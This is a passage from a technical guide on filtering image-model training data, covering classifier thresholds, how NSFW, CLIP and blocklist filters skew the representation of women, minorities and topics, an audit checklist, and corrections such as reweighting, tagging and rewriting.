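| Threshold | Images removed | Precision | Recall | Contamination rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 million | 90% | 57% | 0.69% |
| 0.45 | 3 million | 50% | 94% | 0.09% |
| 0.1 | 10 million | 16% | 99% | 0.02% |

Recall is the least certain of these figures because it depends on the lowest band, where only one unsafe image was found among 5,000. The 95% confidence interval for that band runs from a few hundred unsafe images to about 100,000. At the upper end, recall at the 0.45 threshold would be about 90%. Labelling more low-scoring images would narrow this interval.

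The developer can treat images above the threshold differently depending on their score. In this example, 70% of the images scoring between 0.45 and 0.95 are acceptable, so it may be worth checking them with a slower model that reads the written policy. The smallest LlavaGuard model could process those 2 million images in about 42 hours on one A100. The developer could first test it on the 1,000 images already labelled in that band to see whether it is accurate enough to decide which ones to keep.

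Captions need their own classifier, labelled sample and threshold. After filtering, the developer should label a new random sample of the removed images and another of the remaining ones, because a threshold chosen to suit one sample may perform worse on the rest of the data. The developer needs to label again when it adds a data source or the policy changes. If it keeps the scores with the removed images it archives, it can change the threshold later without collecting the data again.

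## Measuring which people and subjects the filter removes

The threshold example above counts acceptable images without regard to what they show. At a threshold of 0.45, the developer loses about 1.5 million acceptable images out of 100 million. The loss matters little if those images are a random selection, but much more if most of them show women or if they include nearly every picture of a breast examination. To check for this, the developer has to compare the mix of images before and after filtering.

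### How a group's share changes

Suppose a dataset consists of several groups of images that don't overlap. Group 1 makes up a share p₁ of the dataset, and its survival rate s₁ is the fraction of its images that the filter keeps. After filtering, its share is

new share of group 1 = p₁s₁ / (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ)

The denominator adds up what remains of every group. If all groups have the same survival rate, that rate cancels out and the shares stay the same, even if the filter deletes half the data. If the rates differ, a filter that deletes only 1% of the data can remove a rare group entirely.

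OpenAI collected the figures this formula needs when it built DALL·E 2. Its filters for violence and sexual content judged only the images, but every image had a caption, so the company could measure the effect by counting words. Staff chose a handful of keywords, such as "parent", "woman" and "kid", and a program counted them in the captions of the unfiltered and filtered datasets. This took a few minutes for hundreds of millions of captions. Filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common beforehand, the new shares would be

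women: (0.5 × 0.86) / (0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.94) = 0.43 / 0.90 ≈ 47.8%

men: (0.5 × 0.94) / 0.90 ≈ 52.2%

The even split is an assumption, because OpenAI published only the reductions. Caption words also indicate only roughly what the pictures show. A caption such as "bride with flowers" doesn't contain the word "woman", and many captions of people don't mention gender.

### Why the pictures of "a ceo" were almost all men

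OpenAI first noticed the problem in the generated images. When it prompted the copy of GLIDE trained on unfiltered data with "a ceo", most of the results were men. The copy trained on filtered data produced almost only men.

OpenAI suggested two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, even if it contained roughly equal numbers of each. The classifiers may also have been biased against pictures of women because of how OpenAI built them or defined the categories. In the first case, the filter is applying the policy correctly, and a more accurate classifier wouldn't help. In the second, it is making mistakes that better training examples could reduce.

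The overall difference in caption counts is too small to explain the CEO pictures. Suppose women appear in 20% of the unfiltered pictures of CEOs. With survival rates of 0.86 for women and 0.94 for men, women's share would fall only to 18.6%. For it to fall to 5%, pictures of female CEOs would have to survive about a fifth as often as pictures of male ones, which seems unlikely for a filter that removed 5% of the dataset. The generator probably exaggerated a smaller imbalance. OpenAI didn't say how many pictures it looked at, so chance may also have contributed.

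*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), a study of CivitAI, a site where people share AI-generated images, provides some evidence for the first cause. About 85% of the images showing women had a rating other than the safest one, compared with 74% of those showing men. But CivitAI relies partly on automatic classifiers for these ratings, so some of the difference could come from the second cause. AI-generated pictures on one site may also differ from photographs on the wider web.

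### False alarms on harmless pictures

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, 2024) tested for the second cause by running three classifiers on pictures they considered harmless, so every flag counted as a mistake. The classifiers were the detector used for RedCaps, LAION's NSFW detector, and the safety checker from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The pictures came from two datasets in which people had already labelled the apparent gender of everyone shown. Google Conceptual Captions consists of images from the web, and MSCOCO mostly shows everyday scenes. Each supplied over 11,000 images. As a control, the team added 11,685 pictures without people. The table gives the false positive rates.

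| Classifier | Women, web images | Men, web images | Women, MSCOCO | Men, MSCOCO | No people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedCaps detector | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.09% |
| LAION detector | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.1% |

LAION's detector had the largest gap, 17.9 percentage points, on web images. It wrongly flagged only one of the pictures without people, so testing it only on landscapes and furniture would have suggested it was almost perfectly accurate. Most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as playing sport, eating or posing for a camera.

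According to the share formula, these mistakes would reduce the share of web images that include women from 36.3% to 31.9% after filtering with LAION's detector, and from 31.1% to 30.1% in MSCOCO. The team used a threshold of 0.7. Developers who used the same detector at 0.45 or 0.1 will have flagged at least as many images, but the test doesn't show how the gap changes at those thresholds.

The researchers said some of the web images had a more sexually explicit tone. A strict policy might forbid those images, so the 18.5% may include a few correct removals. On MSCOCO, which is the cleaner test, LAION's detector still flagged women about six times as often as men.

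All three classifiers also flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people. On web images, LAION's detector flagged 8.4% of lighter-skinned people and 1.9% of darker-skinned people. The second figure is based on only about 20 flagged images, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The team didn't separate skin tone from gender, so part of the gap could arise if a larger share of the darker-skinned people in the dataset were men.

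The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which classifiers did worst on children. According to the table, LAION's detector wrongly flagged 12.3% of people aged 15 to 29, 3.5% of those aged 30 to 64, and 1.2% of children under 15. Stable Diffusion's checker flagged 9.1% of the children. Many of the flagged children were babies in nappies or without clothes.

The researchers then made heat maps showing which parts of each picture most influenced the score. LAION's detector responded most to faces, especially women's. In one picture it responded to a woman's face, although the man beside her was showing much more skin. The Stable Diffusion checker reacted to sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts.

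Leu and colleagues didn't test OpenAI's classifiers, so they can't determine what happened to DALL·E 2, but they showed that bias in a classifier can be large enough to change a dataset's makeup by itself. They couldn't measure recall because they had no reliable set of NSFW images to test on. The RedCaps detector might therefore have few false alarms only because it flags very little.

### What a quality filter removes afterwards

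Hong and colleagues audited DataComp's CLIP quality filter, which keeps the 30% of image-text pairs with the highest similarity. The CLIP filter ran after the NSFW filters, so the audit can't show whom the NSFW filters removed.

The team took a public sample of 12.8 million pairs and compared the pass rates of different groups. To study gender, it ran 100,000 of the images through Amazon's face-analysis software and kept about 11,000 that contained a single face. There were 42% more male faces than female ones before the CLIP filter and 64% more afterwards, so the female share of these faces fell from 41.3% to 37.9%. Among people under 20, images of girls and young women were more likely to pass than those of boys and young men, but the reverse was true above that age.

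The effects of successive filters compound, because each filter multiplies the ratio of women to men by s_women / s_men. This factor is 0.915 for DALL·E 2's filters and about 0.867 for the CLIP filter. If an evenly split dataset went through two filters with these effects, women would make up about 44% of what remained, whereas either filter alone would leave them with at least 46%.

Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words. The results for race were less predictable. When the team grouped faces by similarity to labelled portraits, the Asian group had the lowest pass rate, followed by the white, Latino and Black groups.

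Language made a larger difference. English captions made up 35.5% of the unfiltered pairs and had a pass rate of 48%, compared with 30% overall. Their share therefore rose to

0.355 × 0.48 / 0.30 ≈ 57%

This is partly because the CLIP model used as the filter was trained on English captions and was worse at matching pictures to text in other languages. Websites with non-Western country domains also had lower pass rates.

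*No Filter* (2024) measured what such a change does to a trained model. It compared CLIP-style models trained only on English image-text pairs with models trained on pairs from around the world. The English-only models were more accurate on ImageNet and other Western-centred tests, but less accurate on tests of cultural and geographical diversity. On photographs of household objects, they fell furthest behind on images from poorer and non-Western homes. A developer who chose a filter by its ImageNet score would therefore pick the English-only one, even though the resulting model works less well for most of the world.

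Some explicit material passed both filters. Hong and colleagues used a service from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, to classify the websites behind 400,000 pairs that had passed the NSFW filter. The service put the sources of 4,104 pairs in its NSFW categories, which include extremism and violence as well as pornography. Of these pairs, 1,038 (25%) also passed the CLIP filter, a rate not far below the average.

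A pair from a pornographic website isn't necessarily explicit, so the researchers read the captions, though they chose not to view the images. They found 211 sexually explicit captions, of which 11 had passed the CLIP filter. Scaled up to DataComp's 12.8 billion pairs, this means about 6.8 million explicit captions before the filter and 350,000 after it. The paper gives a range of 250,000 to 450,000 for the second figure, but because the estimate is based on only 11 captions, a range of about 180,000 to 630,000 is more realistic. The team checked only English captions from websites that Cloudflare had classified as NSFW, so the full total is probably higher.

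The software that estimated gender and race makes mistakes. Hong and colleagues also couldn't establish why the filter's pass rates differed between groups. Some groups may appear more often on websites with poorly written alt-text, which would lower their pass rate under any filter that compares images with captions.

### Word lists and who disappears from text

Developers of image models also filter captions, often with the same tools that language-model developers use. The simplest tool is a blocklist, which removes any document containing a banned word. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, studied the blocklist used for C4, a large collection of English web pages on which Google trained several language models. They rebuilt C4 without the blocklist to examine the documents it had removed.

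The list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 7.6%. The removed documents contained 21% of the text, because a long document has more chances to include a banned word. The researchers sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the sample, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics.

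The team also estimated each document's variety of English. The list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Applying the share formula in reverse to the finished dataset suggests that the filter widened an already large gap, reducing African American English from about 0.11% of documents to 0.07%. The language model used for these estimates was trained on tweets and may be less reliable on longer web pages.

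Among the identity words the team checked, those for sexual orientations were the most likely to appear in removed documents. In a hand-checked sample, 22% of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of these removals were arguably correct, but the mistakes included discussions of same-sex marriage. Dodge and colleagues advised developers to stop using blocklists on web data.

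*What Are They Filtering Out?* compared seven text filters by searching web pages for the names of people listed in Wikidata, a public database. The blocklist used for C4 removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A quality filter trained to prefer pages like those that Reddit users link to removed far more, 33.1% for women and 44.6% for men. Women accounted for 20.6% of the mentions of Westerners before filtering. These removal rates imply that the blocklist would lower that share to 20.3% and the quality filter would raise it to 23.9%, so a developer who checked only the blocklist would miss the larger change.

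This study also found evidence for OpenAI's first cause. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. Part of the gap between women and men therefore came from the filters removing the kind of material they were meant to target.

In a newer audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), the same blocklist flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. Both rates cover only sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. They show which filter was responsible, but they don't establish that sentences about transgender people are more likely to be removed overall.

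Two linguistics students reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences that the systems disagreed on, so the share of unnecessary removals in ordinary web data could be quite different.

### Subjects that go with promotional and sensitive items

Filters remove subjects as well as people. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to sort web pages into 24 topics, such as health or fashion, and 24 formats, such as tutorials or academic writing. To study FineWeb-Edu, the public text-quality classifier, they selected pages at random but in the same proportions of topics and formats that FineWeb-Edu would have chosen. Models trained on these pages gained up to 84% of the improvement that FineWeb-Edu produced. Much of the improvement from a filter meant to select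 educational pages therefore came from changing the mix of topics and formats.

Promotional pages share many surface features with useful ones, including short lines, long lists and unusual symbols. Rules that target these features can therefore remove much technical writing. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *CuraWeb* that a standard set of such rules would keep 32.6% of their web pages, while a version they adjusted by subject kept 87.3%. One standard rule discards pages with too few alphabetic characters, which removes mathematics as well as garbled text. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the rules usually applied to web text would have removed 80–88% of the text in each of Reflection's selected science, code and mathematics collections, or about 1.8 trillion tokens.

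For images, by contrast, the CLIP filter made product photographs more common. Hong and colleagues found that stock-photo and shopping sites had some of the highest pass rates, probably because sellers describe their pictures accurately. The filter also favoured a site where teachers sell worksheets, so it doesn't seem to reject pictures simply because they contain text. A separate filter for advertising could make both product photographs and pictures containing text less common. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Leu and colleagues counted logos, packaging or shop signs, so their audits can't show whether an advertising filter would leave a model unable to recognise a brand or read a label.

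They didn't count pictures of elections either. The text studies suggest that whether political material gets removed depends on the tool. Dodge and colleagues found political documents among those the blocklist removed. But none of the four filters that Stranisci and colleagues tested flagged a sentence accusing the Democrats of using asylum to bring in voters. Three guardrail models, which developers normally use to check a chatbot's conversations, did flag it. Political sensitivity accounted for 23% of the flags that one of these models, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, put on sentences the filters had passed. A developer who used such a model to clean captions might lose pictures of campaign posters and protest signs that an ordinary NSFW filter would keep.

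The evidence on sexual health is also mostly from text. One of the filters in Stranisci and colleagues' audit flagged a description of how doctors examine warts. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) distinguished toxic pages from "topical" ones, which discuss a sensitive subject without being harmful. Topical pages were more common in the filtered datasets C4 and FineWeb than in raw Common Crawl for every category except sexual content. Filters that remove sex education along with pornography would produce this pattern, though it could have other causes. Leu and colleagues' classifiers reacted to bare skin, so similar mistakes are likely in images, but they didn't test medical pictures.

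The most direct evidence that filtering can make an image generator lose subjects comes from an experiment on a different category, pictures of children. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) removed these pictures from two public datasets and trained generators on the rest. They then prompted each model 50 times for a "playground", a "mother" and a "woman", and had people rate the results.

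On LAION-Face, where every picture contains a face, the filtered model was worse at generating playgrounds. The researchers think this is because most people photographed in playgrounds are children, so removing pictures of children also removed pictures of playgrounds. The filter had no such effect on the other dataset, CC3M, which has many pictures without people. On both datasets, the filtered models generated mothers who looked older.

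The team then tried detectors that wrongly removed fewer pictures of adults. On LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older, but on CC3M the model now produced significantly fewer playgrounds. Greater precision therefore doesn't solve the problem, because correctly removing a picture also removes everything else in it. Creţu and colleagues expect larger datasets to leave enough playgrounds for a model to learn from, but not to correct the mix, since the formula gives the same shares for a thousand images as for a billion.

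A standard measure of image quality detected few of these changes. It compares generated pictures with real ones across many subjects at once, so the loss of one subject barely affects the score.

### An audit checklist

A developer can carry out most of these checks on its own data without training a model.

1. Keep the removed items until the audit is finished, and record which filter removed each one. For CSAM, keep only what the law allows. Publishing scores also helps. Aubin and colleagues released one detector's score for every image in MONET, so outsiders can work out what a stricter threshold would remove, though they can't inspect the images already discarded.

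2. List the people and subjects to check before looking at any results. Include acceptable subjects that the policy might endanger, such as breast screening, classical nudes, war reporting, polling stations, packaging and shop signs.

3. Count the matching captions before and after each filter, and calculate survival rates and new shares. Do this separately for safety and quality filters, because their effects can cancel out or add up.

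4. Count combinations as well as single words. "Woman" may survive well overall while "woman" with "doctor" or "beach" does not. For captions in other languages, use translated keywords.

5. Label a random sample of the unfiltered pictures by hand, since captions leave out much of what the pictures show. With 1,000 pictures of women and 1,000 of men, a gap as large as DALL·E 2's 8 points would have a margin of error of about 2.6 points. Rare groups and subjects need a targeted search to find enough examples.

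6. Run each classifier, at the threshold actually used, on harmless pictures of every group and on pictures without people. This measures the classifier's mistakes separately from real differences in the data.

7. Have people review a sample of removed items from each group without seeing the scores. If 80% of the removed pictures of men break the policy but only 30% of those of women do, the classifier needs correcting. If the percentages are similar but more pictures of women are missing, the imbalance comes mainly from the original data or the policy.

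8. Sort the items by subject before filtering and look for subjects with unusually low survival rates, since a list of keywords will miss losses that nobody expected. Li and colleagues labelled all their web pages in this way before cleaning them. For images, a developer can group pictures by their CLIP similarity and inspect the groups that shrink most.

9. Publish the survival rates with the number of items behind each one, and repeat the audit whenever the threshold, the classifier or the data source changes.

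## Correcting the imbalance that filtering creates

An audit can show that a filter has made some kinds of image too rare. If the developer can't restore the removed images, it can give the remaining images of those kinds more weight in training, a technique called reweighting. OpenAI used it for DALL·E 2, adapting a method that Choi, Grover and colleagues developed for image generators in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (2019).

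### How reweighting works

Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of cats and 100 of dogs, and a filter removes 50 of the cats and 75 of the dogs. A generator trained on the remaining photographs would learn to produce two cats for every dog. Doubling the weight of each dog photograph restores the balance, because 25 dogs counted twice have the same influence as 50 cats.

This is easy when someone has labelled the animals. But a filter on web data can affect thousands of kinds of image that nobody has listed, so OpenAI used a classifier to work out the weights. It trained the classifier on equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets to estimate which dataset each image came from.

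Let u be how common a kind of image is in the unfiltered data, and f how common it is in the filtered data. Because the classifier sees equal numbers from each, Bayes' rule gives

P(unfiltered | image) = u / (u + f)

P(filtered | image) = f / (u + f)

Dividing one by the other leaves u / f, which is the correction the image needs:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of being from the unfiltered data, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Images like it are four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data, so each one that remains counts four times.

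In the animal example, dogs make up half of the unfiltered data and a third of the filtered data, so their weight is 1.5. Cats go from half to two-thirds, so their weight is 0.75. A dog still counts twice as much as a cat, and the average weight stays at 1.

The weight also equals the share of all images that the filter kept, divided by the share it kept of that kind of image. DALL·E 2's filters kept about 95% of the data, so a weight of 4 would mean that they kept only about 24% of such images.

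### Why the classifier has to be weak

A very accurate classifier would learn the filter's rule, and the weights would then fail to correct the imbalance. In the example, 75 of the 200 photographs remain after filtering. Each remaining photograph, cat or dog, is one of 200 in the unfiltered data and one of 75 in the filtered data. A classifier that predicted exactly which photographs the filter removes would therefore give every remaining photograph the same weight, 75/200 or 0.375, and cats would still outnumber dogs by two to one.

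A weaker classifier can't identify which individual dog images the filter removes, but it can learn that dogs in general are rarer after filtering. OpenAI used a linear probe on a small CLIP model. The probe multiplies each of the numbers CLIP produces for an image by a fixed factor and adds up the results, so it detects broad categories better than fine distinctions. If a classifier is too weak to distinguish dogs from cats at all, every image again gets the same weight.

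Choi and colleagues recommend checking that the classifier's probabilities are accurate on images it hasn't seen. Of the images it scores at 0.8, about 80% should come from the unfiltered data. Errors matter most when the score is near 1, because moving from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the weight from 49 to 99.

### OpenAI's result

To measure the correction, OpenAI repeated its count of caption words, multiplying each appearance by the weight of its image. Filtering alone had made "woman" 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. With the weights, one word was 1% less frequent than in the unfiltered data and the other 1% more frequent, but the post lists the words and figures in an inconsistent order, so it is unclear which is which. Either way, if the original data had been evenly split, women's share would now be between 49.5% and 50.5%, compared with 47.8% before the correction.

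The weights brought most, but not all, of the keywords OpenAI checked closer to their original frequency. OpenAI also trained the filtered copy of GLIDE further using these weights. On prompts that had shown bias, its pictures became much more like those of the unfiltered copy. OpenAI gave no counts for this test, so the evidence that reweighting fixed the data is stronger than the evidence that it fixed GLIDE.

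### What weights can't fix

Weighting can only change the influence of images that are still in the data, so it cannot compensate if the filter removes every photograph of a breast examination. Choi and colleagues' method assumes that every kind of image in the target data also appears, at least occasionally, in the data being weighted.

The remaining images may also differ from the ones the filter removed. Extra weight on pictures of women in offices can restore the overall share of women without restoring pictures of women playing sport. When the filter targets sexual content, the classifier will also tend to give high weights to images that resemble the removed ones, so pictures of women in swimwear could gain more weight than pictures of female doctors. Weighted counts of word combinations would reveal this, but OpenAI published only totals for single words.

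Large weights cause trouble when few examples survive. Take 1,000 images, of which 990 have a weight of 1 and ten have a weight of 100. Those ten now account for half of the total weight. A standard measure of how much variety remains is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 1,990² / 100,990 ≈ 39

By this measure, the 1,000 images provide about as much information as 39 equally weighted ones. Choi and colleagues point out that a model learns an upweighted group from few examples, so the pictures it generates of that group may vary less.

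The model may also memorise those few images. When OpenAI tested an earlier generator on 50,000 prompts from its training data, it found a few hundred results that copied a training image. Every copied image had near-duplicates in the data. After OpenAI removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the dataset, the same test found no copies. OpenAI didn't test whether large weights have the same effect, but counting one image 100 times is much like including 100 copies of it, so the risk is probably similar. A developer can cap the weights, but this makes the correction less complete.

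Another option is to remove some of the images that have become too common. In the example, deleting half of the remaining cat images would leave 25 of each animal. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) preferred this method, citing earlier evidence that it tends to work better than weighting. They had to drop only about 10% of their data to balance it.

The effect of weights may also fade during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, giving one animal up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights changed the networks' decisions early in training, but the effect had largely disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. By then, a network could classify all its training images correctly, so it no longer had to favour one animal over the other. Alabdulmohsin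 and colleagues argue that this matters less at web scale, where a model is trained on billions of examples only a few times each. Image generators are in a similar position, and OpenAI found that weighting did change its generator's behaviour.

### Choosing a different target

OpenAI weights the filtered data to match the unfiltered data, including its biases. If women appeared in 20% of the pictures of CEOs before filtering, a perfect correction would return them to 20%. OpenAI said fixing the original bias was a harder problem and outside the scope of its post.

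The original method can target a better mix, but it needs a second dataset that already has that mix. Choi and colleagues used a set of celebrity photographs in which 90% of the faces were female, and a smaller balanced set as the target. Of 100 faces from the reweighted generator, a classifier labelled 52 as female and 48 as male. Reweighting reduced the imbalance by an average of 49% across several sizes of balanced set, compared with giving every image equal weight, though the pictures were slightly worse. The smallest balanced set was a tenth of the size of the biased one. At that ratio, a billion web images would require 100 million balanced ones, which few developers could collect.

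Alabdulmohsin and colleagues instead specified the balance they wanted, with equal numbers of men and women and no link between gender and occupation. They trained over 150 CLIP models to test the effect. In one test, they showed a model a picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which was, for example, the nurse. Balancing the data reduced the bias, but the remaining bias was large. The largest gap for any occupation between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on one set of photographs and from 28.4 to 20.5 on another.

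Using balanced data for only the last 10% of training was enough to reduce a model's general tendency to favour one gender. The link between gender and occupation faded more slowly, depending on how much of the training used balanced data. The "ceo" problem is a link between gender and occupation, so if image generators behave like CLIP, a developer should apply the weights from the beginning, not only in a final round of training as OpenAI did in its test.

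Balancing also made the models better at classifying objects but worse at matching pictures with captions, because it removed many images of people. In a larger test with better-filtered data and a newer kind of model, balancing slightly improved both abilities.

### Changing the filter

A developer who still has the removed images should first consider putting some of them back. This restores variety that reweighting the remaining images can't, and it may leave less imbalance to correct.

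One way to correct the imbalance is to replace a broad filter with separate filters and thresholds for narrower categories. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how the company relaxed its general filters for sexual and violent images and added specific ones for graphic sexual content and hateful imagery. OpenAI reports that this enlarged the dataset and reduced the bias against generating women, but gives no figures. Without other corrections, the new model tended to generate people who looked white, female and young. OpenAI had changed other things too, so the filters may not explain why women were now over-represented.

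A looser filter leaves more borderline material in the data. An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive pictures from harmless prompts, including one about a picnic, and OpenAI had to add further safeguards. Stability AI had also relaxed its filter for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Loosening the filter suits a developer whose audit shows many wrong removals and who can block unsafe output when the model is in use. Developers who release open-weight models can't rely on such blocking, because users can switch it off.

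Having people review borderline images is more precise but slower. In the earlier threshold example, 2 million images scored between 0.45 and 0.95. At five seconds each, reviewing them would take about 2,800 hours, and many of the images would be unpleasant to look at. Reviewing 10,000 possible pictures of medical examinations would take only 14 hours. Human review therefore makes most sense for rare subjects that the audit shows are being lost.

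For larger groups, using people's decisions to improve the classifier is more efficient. OpenAI did this with a classifier that checks DALL·E 3's output for sexual content. Many of its training labels were wrong because they came from users' prompts, and a prompt that looks unsafe can still produce a harmless picture. OpenAI scored the pictures with a Microsoft tool, had people check 1,024 of them to choose a threshold, and relabelled the rest automatically. On one test set, the false positive rate fell from 16.9% to 9.6%, while recall stayed at about 87%. There are no comparable figures for how such a review affects the balance of a training set.

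### Replacing the missing images

When a filter removes almost all the images of a subject, the developer needs new ones. If 10,000 pictures of breast screening have been reduced to 100, the developer could license several thousand from a medical publisher instead of giving each remaining picture a weight of 100. DALL·E 3's training data included licensed images, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they corrected any imbalance. Licensing costs money, and professional photographs may look quite different from the ones the filter removed.

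AI-generated images are cheaper. *Illustrious* (Park, Koh and colleagues, 2024) describes a generator of anime-style pictures that had trouble combining the words "doctor" and "boy". In its training data, "doctor" was a character's name as well as a profession. The team added generated images with matching captions, and a later version handled the combination properly. The evidence is a pair of sample pictures, which shows that the method can repair one association but not how reliably. Generated images also carry over the faults of the model that made them. A generator trained on filtered data can't supply a subject it never learned, so the replacements have to come from a different model, and someone should check that they are accurate.

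### Keeping items with a mask or tag

Sometimes only part of an image is unwanted. ByteDance Seed's *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) explains how its team recovered images with watermarks, subtitles or other overlaid text. An earlier filter had excluded all such images, about 35% of the collection. For the new model, the team labelled 15,000 images and trained a detector to draw boxes around the defects. If the boxes covered less than 20% of an image, the team kept it and ignored the boxed areas when calculating the model's error.

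This enlarged the usable training set by 21.7%. If that percentage refers to what the old filter had kept, the method recovered about 40% of the excluded images. It would suit promotional pictures with a small banner or logo better than nudity, where the unwanted part is usually the subject of the picture.

Tagging keeps the whole item. Park and colleagues left explicit images in their data and gave each one a rating tag. Developers of image generators often delete random words from each caption during training so the model learns to handle short prompts. When this deleted the rating, the model learned to associate explicit pictures with innocent captions, and it occasionally produced them unprompted. The team therefore kept every rating during training. They report that leaving out or suppressing these tags when generating images then prevented inappropriate pictures, but they give no measurements.

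Tagging preserves the original mix and adds almost no overhead. But the model learns to produce the material, and anyone who can enter the tag can ask for it. Tagging is an option for legal content in a model for adults, or where the provider controls every prompt.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a version of tagging that removes the knowledge afterwards. They let flagged text change only a small, reserved part of a language model, then set that part to zero when training ended. Unlabelled text on the same subject also tended to change mainly the reserved part, which makes the method more tolerant of labelling mistakes than deleting flagged text is.

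The team used it to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. A strict filter had to delete articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment too. The new method removed more biology for the same performance on other subjects, including neighbouring ones. It needed about 6% more computation to reach a given level of general knowledge. The method is promising for subjects that overlap with acceptable ones, but the model had only 254 million parameters and was trained without images, so the method is unproven for image generators.

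### Rewriting harmful text

Rewriting keeps the subject of a harmful document while changing how the text treats it. *Safety Pretraining* scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and had a language model rewrite those scoring 1 to 3 with explanations and context. It turned pages scoring 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and turned those conversations into short moral lessons. It also inserted a warning tag throughout unsafe passages. When the finished model generated text, a program discarded the possible continuations most likely to lead to the tag.

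The team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different combinations of this data. Every model then received ordinary safety training, followed by training on maths problems, which tends to weaken refusals. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards.

| Training data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% |
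| Adding rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Adding refusals | 25.1% |
| Adding moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Adding warning tags | About 8% |

Deleting everything with a score above 0 made the model slightly less safe than using unfiltered data. The researchers think it hadn't learned to recognise harmful requests. Most filters are much less strict, so removing only the worst pages might not have the same effect. Each row of the table includes the additions above it, so the order matters. Tags worked much better in the main training than in later fine-tuning, where about 30% of harmful requests still succeeded.

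*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same data in a follow-up on timing. Before any safety training, the model trained only on safe pages was again the least safe. Rewriting and tagging did not clearly reduce general ability. Models trained with them from the start averaged 37.2% on seven standard tests, compared with 36.1% for the safe-only model.

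The main drawback is the computation required, since the team generated over 100 billion tokens of new text. Rewriting can also lose facts. One original page described a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewritten version opens with a child asking a parent about an old postcard, and omits the town and the year. A developer should therefore compare a sample of rewritten pages with the originals.

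Neither study measured the balance of people or subjects, and neither used images. The method best suits models that answer in text and need to discuss sensitive topics. In an image-text pair, it can repair a hateful caption on a harmless photograph, but it can't help when the picture itself violates the policy.

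## What filtering does to image generators

Developers filter training data mainly so that the model will produce less of what they removed. OpenAI's comparison of two copies of GLIDE suggested that this works, but the company published no rates. Comparing released generators can't isolate the effect of filtering, because they differ in design, size and later safeguards as well as in their data. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich and colleagues trained one generator design repeatedly and changed only the training images.

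### One generator, seven datasets

The generator has 1.2 billion parameters. Its training images came from three public collections totaling 7.94 million AI-generated images. LlavaGuard, the classifier that takes a written policy as input, rated 96,000 of them (1.2%) unsafe. The researchers built seven datasets from these images and trained a model on each for the same number of steps.

| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images | Unsafe output |
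|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5.0% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

The team reached 5% and 9.6% at full size by adding duplicates of the unsafe images, in equal numbers from nine categories such as nudity, violence and hate.

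Each model then generated 10,000 pictures from the same 10,000 prompts. Of these, 1,000 were ordinary and 9,000 were adversarial (likely to produce unsafe pictures), with 1,000 for each category. Many of the prompts came from sites where people share AI-generated images, so they resemble real requests.

The last column of the table gives LlavaGuard's ratings. Because LlavaGuard comes from largely the same research group, the team also used three outside classifiers, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and Stable Diffusion's safety checker. The share of output rated unsafe varied by classifier, from 9.2% to 19.3% for the model trained on filtered data. But all four classifiers gave that model the lowest rate, followed by the 1.2% model and then the 5% model.

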